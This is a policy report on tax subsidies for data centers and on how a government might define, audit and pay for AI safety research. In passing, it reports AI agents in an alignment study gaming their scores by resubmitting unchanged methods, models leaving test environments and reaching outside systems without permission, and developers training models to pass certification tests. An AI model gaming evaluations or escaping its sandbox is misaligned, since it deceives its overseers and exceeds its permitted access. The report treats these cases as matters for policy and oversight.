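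Both states also exempt replacement equipment, which matters because companies replace servers about every five years. A state could spend less on replacements by exempting only purchases above a base amount. Suppose an operator normally spends $100 million a year on new servers and this year spends $130 million. Exempting the full $130 million would cost Texas $8.1 million, while exempting only the extra $30 million would cost $1.9 million (author's illustration). The operator could bunch two years of purchases into one to exceed the base, so the base should be an average over several years. A company with no earlier site in the state would have no base, so its whole first purchase would qualify.

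A government that wants to support AI in particular must also define an AI data center. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would deny the write-off to AI data centers. It covers facilities that have at least one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that AI relies on, and devote at least 20 percent of their use to AI. It exempts buildings with a high environmental rating.

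Lautz and colleagues note that the bill does not specify how to measure the 20 percent. AI servers might fill 15 percent of a building's floor space and use 40 percent of its electricity, so the same building could be above or below the threshold, depending on the measure. Their revenue estimate ranges from $17.5 billion to $46.6 billion, partly because they do not know what share of data centers would meet the threshold. A subsidy with the same definition would have the same problem, except that companies would try to be counted as AI data centers.

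Occupancy rules affect which companies benefit. Texas requires a single occupant that does not sublet any of the space, which excludes buildings where many customers rent racks. Virginia lets tenants of such buildings take part. The Virginia Economic Development Partnership, which runs the program, allows a tenant to claim refunds back to the date of the data center's own agreement with the state, even if the tenant joined much later. This is generous to tenants, but a refund cannot have persuaded them to buy servers they had already bought.

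### Investment minimums and job conditions

An investment minimum keeps small projects out of a program but does little to limit the cost of large ones, and today's projects are very large. Gainey reports that Texas required nine projects to invest a combined $2.7 billion, and they invested more than $9.1 billion. If the same share of the required and actual investment was taxable, the state lost about 3.4 times as much tax revenue on the nine projects as the minimums implied, while the number of jobs they had to create stayed the same.

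The job requirements are small relative to the subsidy. A company that buys $500 million of taxable equipment for a large Texas project saves $31.25 million in state tax and must create 40 jobs, so the state forgoes about $781,000 per required job (author's calculation). A company that only just meets the $500 million minimum would save less, because spending on buildings also counts toward the minimum. In Virginia, about 68 percent of reported investment in 2025 was exempt equipment and software. At that share, Texas would forgo about $534,000 per required job.

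But it leaves out local sales tax, which can add up to two percentage points. Large projects are exempt from that tax too, according to a Texas Comptroller (2017) exemption form. With a 2 percent local exemption included, the cost on $500 million of purchases is about $1.03 million per required job.

Virginia's terms look much better on paper. A company making the minimum investment of $150 million would save about $8.8 million in tax, or $176,000 for each of the 50 required jobs (author's calculation). According to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), companies reported 1,610 new jobs and $1,941.4 million of tax savings in fiscal 2025. That is about $1.2 million per new job. Dividing by all 9,395 jobs at the data centers gives about $207,000 per job, but the state would have to forgo a similar sum every year to keep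 that ratio. Neither figure accounts for jobs that would have existed without the exemption.

Data centers employ few people because most of their cost is equipment. Industry representatives told JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. To qualify as a large project in Texas, a data center must have at least 250,000 square feet and 40 new jobs, so a typical site of that size would qualify only if its contractors counted.

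Construction employs many more people, but only temporarily. Under the legal definition in Texas Comptroller (2023), a qualifying job must be a permanent position that will last at least five years.

A job condition can also favor companies that are already large. Virginia requires only one agreement per locality, however many sites an operator runs there, the agency's chief executive told lawmakers (WTVR, 2026). An operator with five data centers in one county might need to create 50 jobs in all, while five rivals with one each would need to create 250 between them (author's illustration). The larger operator should easily meet the condition, but the newcomers may have to hire people they do not need.

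Wage conditions probably change little, since JLARC found that data center jobs already tend to pay well. They can still stop a company from meeting its job quota with low-paid positions.

Job conditions are popular partly because states earn much of their tax revenue from workers. Virginia's tax department estimates that data center investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 will bring in about $1.7 billion of state revenue over five years, mostly from taxes on workers' income and spending. It expects them to bring in about $3.6 billion of local revenue, mostly from property taxes. Yet the state bears most of the exemption's cost, about $1.6 billion of the $1.9 billion total in 2025, according to Virginia Business (2026).

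Data centers add a large amount of taxable property, so a state that wants to recover its subsidy would do better to ask for a share of the property tax than to require jobs. It could, for example, limit the sales tax exemption to projects that pay full local property tax, and arrange for localities to share some of the revenue with the state. Property tax revenue grows with the size of the project, while a 40-job requirement is the same for a $500 million site and a $5 billion one.

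### Duration

An exemption that lasts 20 years covers several generations of equipment. If a company spends $500 million on servers, replaces them at the same price every five years and never adds a job, it makes $2 billion of exempt purchases over the 20 years. Texas would forgo $125 million, or about $3.1 million for each of the 40 jobs. Discounted at 8 percent a year, the cost is about $1.9 million per job (author's calculation).

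The Texas exemption can last longer than the jobs it requires. Texas checks that each job lasts at least five years, and its published terms contain no later job requirement. A company could meet the condition, cut its staff in year 12 and keep buying servers tax-free until year 20. It would be better to renew the exemption every five years, when the company is about to replace its equipment, and only if it still meets its commitments.

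Sudden jumps in duration also create odd incentives. A standard Texas project that invests $249 million gets 10 years of tax exemption, and one that invests $250 million gets 15. If the company plans to buy $200 million of replacement servers in years 11 to 15, the last $1 million of investment saves it $12.5 million in later taxes (author's calculation). Adding a few months for each extra $10 million would remove the jump.

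A long exemption helps a company that commits billions of dollars to a site predict the tax it will owe there. A subsidy that lawmakers may cancel has less influence on which state the company chooses, so the law should specify what happens to existing projects if the program closes. Texas left this open, and the repeal bills that National Law Review describes differ on whether the 138 certified data centers would keep their exemptions.

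### Caps

A cap limits the government's loss when its forecast is wrong. LeRoy and Tarczynska found in April 2025 that no state capped how much one facility or company could save, or how much the state's program could cost in a year. They also document how poor the forecasts were. In February 2023, Texas expected its exemption to cost about $130 million in fiscal 2025, but in January 2025 it raised that estimate to $1 billion.

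Brad Reynolds, the comptroller's chief revenue estimator, told senators in July 2026 that the early forecasts had underestimated both the number of projects and their size. The latest forecast is already out of date. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the state had certified 59 more data centers so far that year and expected to certify about 10 a month from then on. If each spent only the $200 million minimum, all of it on taxable equipment, a year of new certifications would commit Texas to forgoing $1.5 billion (author's calculation).

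The simplest cap is an annual statewide limit. But if companies claim the subsidy first come, first served, none can be sure of receiving it when choosing a site, and the money may go to whoever files fastest. A state can avoid this by reserving part of the limit for each project at certification and refusing new projects once the full amount is reserved. Texas already certifies projects one by one, so it could do this without much new administration.

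A limit per company instead restricts the largest recipients. The Commonwealth Institute notes that five companies received 82 percent of the $928.6 million that companies saved through Virginia's benefit in 2023. If each of the five received more than $50 million, an annual limit of $50 million per company would have cut that total by at least $511 million, assuming no company invested less (author's calculation).

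The drawback of a cap is that a company that has reached it pays full tax on the next server, so the exemption no longer encourages it to buy more. This matters most when a company is deciding how many servers to add to a campus it already has. If it is choosing between Virginia and Ohio for a whole campus, it compares the total savings, so a capped exemption can still tip the choice.

A third kind of cap limits the subsidy per job. At $250,000 per job, a project with 40 jobs could save up to $10 million, the tax on $160 million of purchases at the Texas rate (author's calculation). However, this cap rewards companies for adding staff to a business that needs few.

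### Reporting

An exemption at the point of sale gives officials little information. In Texas, a buyer gives the seller a certificate with its registration number, and the seller does not have to check the number. The buyer keeps the records, and the state keeps the company's application confidential. Red River Radio's *Lawmakers Question Skyrocketing Costs of Texas Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) reports that the state does not track the overall economic effect of data centers.

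Virginia has done better since a 2021 law required every company that uses the exemption to report its jobs, wages, investment, exempt purchases and tax savings each year. In fiscal 2025 the state received 62 reports, and 56 of the companies had saved tax. Before the state improved its methods, its estimates could be badly wrong. LeRoy and Tarczynska note that Virginia first put the cost for fiscal 2022 at $81 million, and a year later put it at $411 million.

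The reports still have two weaknesses. Companies supply the figures, and no state agency verifies them. Some companies claimed a larger tax saving than their reported equipment purchases would produce, possibly because they had counted cooling equipment as construction. The law also lets the state publish only totals, so a resident cannot find out what a particular data center received.

LeRoy and Tarczynska found that 12 of the 32 states with data center incentives did not publish even the total cost. In 2024, Indiana's fiscal analysts said they could not give a figure without breaching taxpayer confidentiality, because so few companies had claimed the exemption.

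A new program can avoid this by requiring each company to consent to publication before it receives anything. Companies have some reason to resist, since server purchases reveal their plans to rivals, and Reynolds described "a lot of deliberate secrecy" around new projects. Publishing each site's figures after a two-year delay would protect most of those plans and still let the public see the cost.

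Late or false reports also need a penalty. Warner's bill would require large data centers to disclose their electricity and water use, with fines of up to $50,000 a day for negligent failures and $100,000 for deliberate ones. It would also void any confidentiality agreement that blocks a required disclosure. A state could apply both rules to the disclosure of tax savings.

### Self-certification and clawbacks

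Texas lets companies certify their own plans, start buying tax-free immediately and show five years later that they kept their promises. Of 138 certified data centers, only 20 had entered the audit process by July 2026, and six of those had failed or withdrawn. According to The Texas Tribune, at least four had not created the required jobs, one building was too small, and one company reported its power agreement had fallen through. Reynolds said some companies struggled to create even 20 jobs.

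Six out of 20 is a high failure rate, but the other 118 data centers may do better or worse. Audits happen at a project's fifth anniversary, so they mostly cover sites from before the AI boom. Newer sites are larger, which makes it easier to reach 20 jobs but makes each failure more expensive.

A clawback makes a company repay the subsidy if it misses its commitments. Texas requires the company to repay all the tax it avoided, with penalties and interest from the date of each purchase. Gainey reports that one company that gave up its certification had to repay nearly $5.6 million.

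Charging interest on repayments is essential. If a company saved $31.25 million at the start and repaid only that amount five years later, it would have avoided about $14.7 million in interest at a rate of 8 percent (author's calculation). Virginia also lets companies use the exemption before they meet their targets, and each company negotiates its repayment terms with VEDP.

Requiring a company to repay everything for a small shortfall is harsh and can encourage cheating. Suppose a company has saved $12.5 million and created 18 of its 20 required jobs. Under an all-or-nothing clawback, it would have to repay the full $12.5 million, so it has a strong reason to invent the last two jobs, for example by moving two office workers onto the data center's payroll. Under a proportional clawback, it would repay 10 percent, or $1.25 million, plus interest (author's illustration). The company would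 have less reason to cheat, and officials might find the smaller penalty easier to enforce.

The state could also check earlier, by reviewing jobs and investment every year from the second year and suspending the exemption for projects that fall behind until they catch up. Collecting the tax first and refunding it once the company has met its targets would protect the state better, because it would never have to recover money from a bankrupt company. But companies would have to finance the tax in the meantime, which makes the subsidy worth less to them. A five-year delay would reduce the present value of a $31.25 million refund to about $21.3 million at an 8 percent discount rate (author's calculation). The government could pay some interest on the refund to make up the difference.

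### Paying for compute directly

Most AI companies rent compute instead of building data centers, so a tax exemption on servers benefits them only if their supplier passes on the saving. A government can instead give them vouchers for part of their compute bills, or time on publicly owned machines. Besides Beijing, Qian and colleagues name Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu among the Chinese cities that subsidize computing for AI companies.

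Beijing's budget of 100 million yuan a year is roughly $14 million at about 7 yuan to the dollar, which Virginia's tax exemption cost every three days in fiscal 2025 (author's calculation). The fixed budget also caps Beijing's spending. If demand doubles, the city can pay a smaller share of each bill or support fewer companies, while Virginia must forgo twice as much tax.

Companies have less reason to use compute carefully when a voucher covers more of the bill. A company that runs $1 million of unnecessary training wastes $700,000 of its own money if the voucher covers 30 percent, and none if the compute is free. A higher share makes sense for university researchers and small companies that cannot pay, but the government then has to judge each project itself, because applicants have little reason to ask for less than they could use.

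Vouchers, like exemptions, can pay for spending that would have happened anyway. Suppose a startup plans to spend $1 million on compute and receives a voucher for $300,000. If it still buys $1 million of compute, the voucher only frees $300,000 for other uses. Paying only for compute above last year's bill would reduce this problem for established companies, but not for new ones.

Vouchers are easier to aim at safety than exemptions are, because a government can give one to a named team for a named project. An exemption goes to whoever buys the servers, which may be a landlord with no part in developing AI. A government could offer vouchers to outside researchers who test frontier models for dangerous abilities. This would add safety research without giving frontier developers cheaper compute to race with, which Jensen and colleagues' model identifies as the main danger of an untied subsidy.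 The government could learn from the supplier's records how much compute a team used, but not what the team used it for, so it would also need to see the results.

The Virginia and Texas exemptions and the federal write-off do not require AI safety work. The closest requirement is in Texas, where a data center must have fire suppression, restricted access and video surveillance, which protect the building and perhaps make the equipment harder to steal. Qian and colleagues do not mention a safety condition in the Chinese programs.

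Texas could add a safety condition fairly easily in legal terms, because it registers the owner, the operator and the single occupant of each data center separately. It could require an occupant that trains frontier models to spend a quarter of its tax saving on outside safety testing, which would be $7.8 million on $500 million of purchases (author's calculation). A developer that already spent that much on outside testing could comply without doing anything new. The comptroller's auditors would also have to decide what counts as safety testing, which is much harder than checking the 20-job requirement.

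## Defining safety work so that it can be checked

Safety work is hard to define because much of it also makes a better product.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten ways AI models misbehave. One is hallucination, where a model makes claims that its sources do not support. Another is prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading. A company that sells an AI assistant to law firms would want to fix both even without a subsidy. It has less commercial reason to work on power seeking, where a model takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage.

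One engineer may do both kinds of work with the same tools. If she spends Monday reducing hallucinations and Tuesday testing whether the model would help someone build a weapon, her payroll record is the same for both days.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted AI papers into ethics and safety and compared the result with an earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller. The two classifications agreed closely on ethics, but Roytburg and Miller counted many more papers as safety because they included robustness (working reliably in unusual conditions) and explainability (showing why a model gave an answer). A subsidy that used the broader definition would fund a good deal of ordinary product development.

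### Testing a list of research areas on five jobs

The 25 percent credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in 2025 covers eight areas: governance, security, safety, bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and human-AI collaboration. Each has a one-line description, which the table applies to five jobs (author's own assessment).

| Job | Areas it could claim | Does the wording cover it? | Would the developer pay for it anyway? |
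|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | Alignment, transparency | Yes | Partly |
| Red-teamer, who attacks a model to find its weaknesses | Security, safety | Partly | Partly |
| Security engineer | Security, data privacy | Yes, if the work is research | Mostly |
| Content moderator, who reviews reported conversations | None clearly | No | Mostly |
| Engineer training a model to follow instructions | Alignment, safety, human-AI collaboration | Yes | Yes |

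An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions is the easiest to claim as a safety hire, although a developer needs that work done anyway to sell a chatbot. The proposal describes alignment as "approaches to ensuring AI systems align with human values", and doing what people ask is arguably one of those values. If that argument failed, the developer could claim the work as research on "effective human-AI interaction paradigms".

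The red-teamer has more trouble qualifying. The security area covers developing protections against attacks, which may exclude someone who finds an attack and leaves a colleague to fix it. The safety area covers research on robustness, but a test of whether a model could help design a pathogen has little to do with robustness, since the model may be working perfectly. Some of the most clearly safety-relevant work therefore qualifies only if the definitions are read generously.

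Small changes in wording can also change which work qualifies. The original fairness area covers methods for reducing discrimination. Haykel rewords it as methods for ensuring that all users "enjoy comparable benefits", so a developer could claim the cost of improving its chatbot's Hindi.

A narrower definition could set two conditions. The work must address a harm on a short published list, such as help with building weapons, large cyberattacks, theft of a model or loss of control over it. Its main output must be a measurement of that harm or a way to reduce it. The red-teamer testing for pathogen design would qualify, as would a security engineer who protects the model, but not one who protects the customer database. The moderator and the instruction engineer would not qualify. An alignment researcher would have to show which harm each project addresses.

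This definition leaves out work on bias and privacy violations, though both cause real harm. A government that wants to subsidise that work would do better to create a separate credit, because a single broad list gives developers more ways to claim ordinary work as safety work.

### How existing rules describe the work

The European Union and California have already written rules that describe safety work for frontier developers. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, says the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice mainly addresses four legal duties: testing models for severe risks, reducing those risks, reporting serious incidents and securing models against attack. The chairs who drafted the chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

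The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also expects companies to give the people responsible for these risks enough staff, money and computing power, but it does not specify how much is enough.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, the use of outside assessors, protection of unreleased models from theft, and internal governance (Mayer Brown, 2025). The law sets no minimum number of safety staff. It comes closest to defining a safety worker in its whistleblower protections, which, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, cover employees responsible for assessing or managing AI risks.

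Both sets of rules are a useful starting point because they describe tasks instead of job titles. But a definition that works for whistleblowers could be expensive in a tax credit. Protecting an extra employee from retaliation costs the state almost nothing, while a 25 percent credit on a $300,000 salary would give the developer $75,000 for each extra employee. The developer would then have good reason to add "assessing risks" to hundreds of job descriptions.

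A credit that covers legally required tasks would pay developers for work they must do anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require each developer that claims the credit to publish a policy on how it manages dangerous capabilities. That condition adds little for developers that must already publish a safety framework under SB 53. The frameworks are more useful to auditors, who could ask which of the listed risks each subsidised project addresses.

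### Five ways to draw the line

A government has several ways to separate safety work from other work, and they can be combined.

| Method | What officials check | Main cost | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job title | Payroll and staff lists | Very low | Rename existing jobs |
| Share of time | Timesheets and project records | Staff must record their hours | Count doubtful hours as safety |
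| Approval in advance | A written project plan | Expert reviewers, and delay | Write a good plan, then do other work |
| Published output | Papers and reports | Disclosure of sensitive findings | Publish many weak papers |
| Certified result | Tests of the finished model | Expert testing | Train the model to pass the test |

Job titles are the easiest condition to check, but also the easiest to change. Other staffing conditions can be hard to check. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tax cut for high-tech companies that required at least 10 percent of a company's workers to be in research and 30 percent to have college degrees. The paper notes that tax authorities find it hard to verify what kinds of workers a company employs.

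Counting time suits people who do both kinds of work, but small exaggerations add up. Suppose 100 researchers earn $300,000 each and spend 30 percent of their time on safety. If they report 40 percent, the developer claims the equivalent of 10 more full-time safety researchers than it has. At a credit rate of 25 percent, the overstatement is worth $750,000 a year (author's calculation).

With advance approval, a developer knows whether it will be paid before it commits any money. But advance approval suits research poorly, because researchers change direction when an experiment fails, and a developer may not want to wait months for permission to test a model it plans to release in weeks.

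Haykel favours publication partly because it lets outsiders assess whether the credit is producing meaningful research. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let companies redact sensitive findings. Companies would often have to do so, because a description of how a model could help an attacker is itself dangerous, and a security engineer who did a good job may have nothing safe to publish.

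Certifying a result avoids the question of who did what. It also addresses a weakness in the other methods: safety staff can do their jobs and still have no effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that OpenAI's Preparedness Team reportedly rushed its tests of the GPT-4o model in 2024 to meet the launch date. An analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded the company's own standard for harmful persuasion. The testers' hours would still have earned a credit based on time. As with the certified compute subsidies discussed earlier, the difficulty is finding a test that a developer cannot game.

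The most practical combination is probably for developers to register each project before work starts, claim only for time spent on registered projects, and deposit the results with the government if they are too sensitive to publish. Registration would not need approval, so it would cause no delay, but it would give auditors a dated description to compare with the work. Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, similarly recommends detailed documentation as a defence against "safety-washing", or passing off ordinary work as safety work.

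### How much relabelling to expect

The best evidence on relabelling comes from the Chinese tax cut. After a 2008 reform, qualifying companies paid 15 percent income tax instead of 25 percent. To qualify, large companies had to spend at least 3 percent of sales on research, medium-sized companies 4 percent and small companies 6 percent.

Chen, Liu and colleagues examined about 1.2 million annual tax records from 2008 to 2011. Companies clustered just above the threshold for their own size and not at the thresholds for other sizes, so the tax cut clearly changed what they reported. The researchers compared this pattern with an estimate of what it would have been without the thresholds, and calculated that reported research rose by 24.5 percent among large companies near the threshold in 2011.

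Some of that increase was other spending relabelled as research. Chinese accounting rules treat research as a type of administrative expense, so a company can easily classify travel or office costs as research. Other administrative costs fell sharply right at the threshold. For large companies, the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Chen, Liu and colleagues modelled how companies choose between real research and relabelling, and estimated that 24.2 percent of reported research was relabelled.

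Companies had a strong incentive to relabel other spending as research. Suppose a company has sales of 300 million yuan and a profit of 30 million, and spends 7 million on research. It needs to spend 9 million to qualify for the tax break. By relabelling 2 million of office costs as research, it saves 3 million in tax without doing any more research (author's illustration).

The drop in other costs does not by itself prove relabelling. Chen, Liu and colleagues point out that companies might really have moved money from administration to research, or started to record research that they had previously missed. This ambiguity would be worse for a safety credit. If a developer's safety staff rises from 50 to 80 while its other research staff falls from 500 to 470, the totals do not show whether 30 people changed what they do, as the government wanted, or only their job titles.

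An auditor would need to follow the 30 people to tell the difference. Project records, code changes and logs of computer use from before and after the move would show whether they took up new work. If they kept the same manager, worked on the same code and ran the same kinds of experiments, the developer probably relabelled them. The law should require companies to keep these records from a date before the credit begins, because a company could otherwise reorganise its teams before the records start.

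Officials can miss much of the error and fraud in a subsidy when they do not check claims at random. For 2020–21, the UK tax authority, HMRC, first estimated that error and fraud made up 5.5 percent of the value of its research relief for small and medium-sized companies. After investigating a random sample of claims, it raised the estimate to 24.4 percent, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023).

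| Year | Small and medium-sized company scheme | All research relief |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 24.4% | 16.7% |
| 2021–22 | Over 25% | 17.6% |
| 2022–23 | 14.7% | 9.9% |
| 2023–24 | 11.1% | 6.4% |

Not all of this was deliberate. *Error and fraud in R&D tax credits* (2026) reports that about half of the claims in the first random sample broke the rules in some way, but HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10 percent. It also mentions a claim based on footballers' wages. In later checks, HMRC rejected almost one in three sampled claims completely because no qualifying research had taken place, according to notltd's *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud*. Claims prepared with help from specialist advisers did slightly worse than the rest.

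Rates then fell as the government tightened the rules. Since 2023, every company making a claim has had to submit a form describing its projects, and HMRC told auditors that this had helped to reduce bad claims. Even so, in HMRC's next random sample, 109 of the 334 claims from small and medium-sized companies that it finished checking included some spending that did not qualify.

HMRC estimated a much lower error and fraud rate for large companies, 1.3 percent for 2023–24, after experienced staff reviewed 106 of their claims. This rate may be more relevant to frontier developers, which are large, but HMRC's staff only had to decide whether work was research at all. Training a more powerful model and testing it for dangerous abilities could both pass that test, so the low rate is weak evidence of how often a developer would report one as the other.

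A safety credit does have one advantage over these programs, because if it went only to frontier developers, there might be 15 claims a year and the government could audit all of them. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that when companies can easily relabel their spending, China's threshold can work better than an ordinary credit because officials have to audit only the few companies that cross it.

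### Whether reviewers can judge quality

Experts often disagree about which safety research is good, so a government that wants to pay only for good research may struggle to identify it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 AI-written research proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone, then again after discussing it in pairs.

When a researcher preferred one of two proposals before the discussion, researchers from the other pair agreed 53 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which reached 68 percent only for judgments the first researcher felt strongly confident about afterward.

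Baig and colleagues estimate that experts agree only 77 percent of the time on their final benchmark, even though its 92 pairs of proposals were selected to be clear cases. For a pair to be included, one researcher had to be strongly confident about both proposals and score them at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

Adding reviewers helps only when each has some ability to tell the proposals apart. If three reviewers are each right 77 percent of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 87 percent of the time. If each is right 53 percent of the time, the majority is right only 54 percent of the time (author's calculation).

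A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. A government could give reviewers far more time. Four reviewers spending a full day on a project at $150 an hour would cost $4,800, while a 25 percent credit on a $1 million project costs $250,000 (author's calculation). More time would probably help, but it would not remove disagreements about which research matters. *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports that two experts' scores for 50 research proposals had a correlation of only 0.56, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

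AI reviewers are not yet a good substitute. The best model Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the experts' preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. *SoundnessBench* (2026) found that AI models given standard instructions approved about 65 percent of proposals that experts considered unsound. When told to be harsher, the models caught about 85 percent of unsound proposals, but their overall score, which also penalises rejecting good ones, rose only from 48.7 to 56.6 percent.

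Reviewers may find it easier to decide whether a project is safety work than whether it is good safety work. Before a law takes effect, officials can test how consistently reviewers identify safety work by giving two of them the same 100 project descriptions and comparing their answers. They should correct the result for agreement by chance. At one screening step in *Whose Safety?*, two AI models agreed on 85 percent of papers, but most papers passed, so chance alone would have produced about 72 percent agreement (author's calculation from the published figures). Cohen's kappa, which measures the share of possible agreement beyond chance that was achieved, was only 0.46.

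If reviewers agree well on what counts as safety work but poorly on its quality, the credit should depend only on whether a project counts as safety work. Paying more for projects that reviewers score highly would add cost and make the subsidy amount partly random.

### What to count when AI agents do the research

A hiring credit is based on the assumption that hiring more people produces more research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested AI agents that do some of this research themselves. For each of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a way to retrain a small AI model, ran the training for about 30 minutes on one chip, looked at the score and tried again. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems.

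The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. At those rates, a developer could buy about 250,000 hours of agents' time or 6,700 hours of researchers' time for $1 million, not counting the chips on which the agents run their experiments (author's calculation).

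A headcount would include the staff a developer hires but not the AI agents it runs. A developer that tripled its safety research by running more agents would therefore receive nothing from a hiring credit. The credit would also pay in full for a developer that hired 50 people and gave them little to do.

People still matter for the work that agents do badly. Researchers chose the tests that the agents were trying to pass, and many safety problems have no such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on those problems could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving a developer wrongly confident that its system is safe. The agents also need supervision. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, including agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. A hiring credit could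 therefore cover people who design tests and check agents' work, though it would no longer measure how much research a developer does.

Automation also weakens publication as a check. Each agent had to write a short paper, with at least five references, before every experiment, so a developer could produce thousands of papers at little cost. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used those papers for a more promising check. They froze each paper before the agent saw any results, and a separate AI monitor compared it with the code and rejected the method if the two did not match. Government auditors could check registered safety projects the same way.

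An alternative to counting people is to count the compute that a developer spends on safety, but this can go badly without a precise definition. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its compute to its new "superalignment" team. Less than a year later, the company disbanded the team, and both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

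Outsiders could not check the pledge while it was in force, because OpenAI did not publish its total compute or the team's use of it. It was also unclear which total the pledge referred to. Arbel describes it as a share of the compute OpenAI had already secured, and Americans for Responsible Innovation describes it as a share of the company's compute budget. If a company has 100 units of compute when it pledges 20% and 1,000 units three years later, the team gets 20 units under the first reading and 200 under the second (author's illustration).

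A subsidy tied to compute would have to define total compute, for example as all the chip-hours a developer uses in a quarter, on owned or rented chips. Auditors could check the rented share against cloud suppliers' bills. The developer would also have to assign each safety job to a registered project when it starts the job. It could still run ordinary training under a safety project's name, so auditors would need to pick jobs at random and compare their code with the project's description.

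## Setting the terms of a safety hiring credit

Once officials can tell safety work from other work, they must still decide how much to pay for it and when a company must return the money. Two proposals go into this level of detail.

### The two proposals

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a 25 percent tax credit on safety research for frontier developers that spend more on it than they did the year before. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit, which would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it. The group chose ten years to give companies time to plan and lawmakers a reason to review the results. Axios reported that the group would press Republicans to add the credit to the 2025 budget bill, but the law passed that July did not include it.

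Haykel's hypothetical developer, Matrix, spends $40 million on qualifying research. His wording leaves unclear whether the resulting $10 million comes off Matrix's tax or its taxable income. After the ordinary deduction for research costs, the research would cost Matrix $21.6 million in the first case and $29.5 million in the second (author's calculation, assuming Matrix keeps the full deduction). A bill should therefore state that the amount comes off the tax owed.

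Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose combining a credit for safety research with penalties for unsafe developers. According to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed their 2025 draft, the credit would cover alignment research, tests against attack, tools for understanding how models make decisions, and staff training in secure design. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel recommend starting with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refining them later, because they think waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research. Buyers of certified AI products would also get a credit, which Arbel suggests could be, for example, 10 percent of the price.

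A developer that creates a preventable risk would pay a tax surcharge, which would rise for repeated or worse failures. A developer that claimed safety credits and then had a significant safety failure would also have to repay the credits. The money would fund independent safety research and better tests.

Suppose Matrix claims $10 million a year and must repay all the credits it has claimed if it has a serious failure. A safety project that cuts the chance of such a failure from 10 to 8 percent saves Matrix an expected $200,000 of repayments after one year of credits and $1 million after five (author's illustration). The incentive grows as the developer claims more, but it remains small for a large company. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*, OpenAI's revenue in March 2026 was running at about $2 billion a month, so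 repaying $50 million would cost it less than a day's revenue. A careless developer that never claimed the credit has nothing to repay, so the surcharges matter more than repayment.

Repayment could also discourage companies from reporting failures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models left test environments and accessed outside systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own. If each disclosure could cost a developer five years of credits, its lawyers would look for reasons to call an incident minor. The law could reduce that incentive by requiring smaller repayments from developers that report a failure promptly and larger ones from those that conceal it.

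Arbel bases his case for the credit on the Orphan Drug Act, after which hundreds of drugs for rare diseases won approval. But that law also gave each approved drug seven years of exclusive sales, so the approvals cannot be attributed to its tax credit alone. A safety credit would come without a protected market, so it might have less effect even at the same rate.

### Last year's spending as the base

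A credit can require spending to exceed last year's and still apply to all of this year's spending. In Haykel's example, Matrix spends $40 million and earns 25 percent of the full amount. This creates a cliff. If Matrix spent $39.9 million last year, it gets nothing for spending the same again but $10 million for spending $100,000 more.

The cliff also penalises a developer for a temporary increase in spending. Suppose Matrix spends about $40 million every year, with just enough growth to qualify, and earns about $30 million of credits over three years. If it adds a one-off $20 million project in the first year, it earns $15 million that year. It earns nothing in the second year, because its spending has fallen from $60 million to $40 million. In the third year it earns $10 million. Its total is $25 million, so the extra project has cost it about $5 million of credits (author's illustration).

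The other way is an incremental credit, which pays 25 percent only on spending above last year's. It removes the cliff but almost destroys the incentive. An extra dollar of research this year earns 25 cents now, but it raises next year's base by a dollar, which costs the developer 25 cents of credit a year later. At a 10 percent discount rate, the credit on that dollar is worth

0.25 − 0.25/1.10 = 0.023

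or about 2.3 percent. The same happens with a permanent job. A researcher who costs $1 million a year earns the company $250,000 in the first year and nothing afterwards, because the salary is then part of the base. Employing the researcher indefinitely costs $11 million in today's money, of which $250,000 is again 2.3 percent (author's calculation).

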